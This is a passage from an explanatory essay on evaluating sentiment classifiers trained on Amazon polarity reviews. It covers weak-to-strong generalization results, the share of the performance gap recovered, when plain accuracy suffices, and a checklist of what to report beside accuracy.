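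Weak-to-strong studies train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measure whether the student outperforms its teacher. This setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) lists Amazon polarity as one of five datasets in the code OpenAI released for this research. Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger versions of it as students. On all four datasets they tried, including Amazon polarity, the students had a lower test loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong answers most, than the teacher.

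Mulgund and Pabbaraju also proved that, under certain assumptions, the student's loss improves by at least as much as the student disagrees with the teacher, apart from a small error term. The result holds however the labels are produced, so a spurious cue in Amazon polarity would not invalidate it, though the cue would change what the student had become better at.

Many of these studies report the share of the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its teacher divided by the gain over the same teacher of a strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 88%, the student 93% and the strong model 96%. The student has then recovered 5/8, or 63%, of the gap. On reviews in which a cue no longer predicts the label, the three scores might be 87%, 89% and 95%, and the share would be only 25%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025)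 found that ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only 11% of the gap for one pair of models and 30% for another when the text came from a different distribution. That experiment didn't isolate spurious cues, but it shows that the share can be low when the data change.

### Where the plain score is enough

For someone who wants to sort more reviews of the same kind, the plain score is the right measure. If software buyers complain more than others and will continue to, "install" is useful evidence about an unread review, and a classifier that ignores it will make more mistakes. Someone who only needs the rating doesn't need to know whether the word expresses an opinion. The choice of classifier then depends on accuracy and speed. In the tests by Sada and colleagues, Naive Bayes took 0.06 milliseconds per review, compared with about 13 seconds for the prompted 27-billion-parameter model.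 Using the large model only for the 43% of reviews on which Naive Bayes was least confident gave 97.2% accuracy, close to the large model's 97.8%.

The plain score can also help predict a model's accuracy on other data. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the amount of training data and the length of training. Models with higher accuracy on Amazon also tended to have higher accuracy on SST, SemEval and DynaSent, and the relationship was roughly linear. Of two models, the one with the higher Amazon score was usually the better choice for the other datasets too.

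This defence requires future reviews to resemble the test reviews, and few will. New Amazon reviews include 3-star reviews, very short and very long texts, and reviews of products that didn't exist in 2013, and positive reviews outnumber negative ones six to one. The defence also fails when people have a reason to exploit a cue. A seller who learns that a filter treats some harmless phrase as a sign of praise can add the phrase to fake reviews. The defence doesn't apply to claims about how a model works, because two models with the same score can use different evidence.

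### What to report beside the accuracy

- The version of the data, the number of training and test reviews, and whether the model read titles, bodies or both. For a prompted model, the exact prompt and the method of reading its answer.
- The confidence interval, the number of training runs, and a paired test for any claim that one model beats another.
- Accuracy on each class, and precision in the proportions expected in use.
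- The score of a word-count classifier on the same reviews.
- Human judgments of a few hundred errors, made without seeing the label or the model's answer.
- The share of test reviews with near copies in the training data, separately for each class, and accuracy without them. For a pretrained model, also its accuracy on reviews written after its training ended.
- Accuracy on reviews in which a named cue points to the wrong label, beside that of a comparison model trained with the cue balanced.
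- Accuracy on reviews from at least one other site, beside that of the same kind of model trained there.
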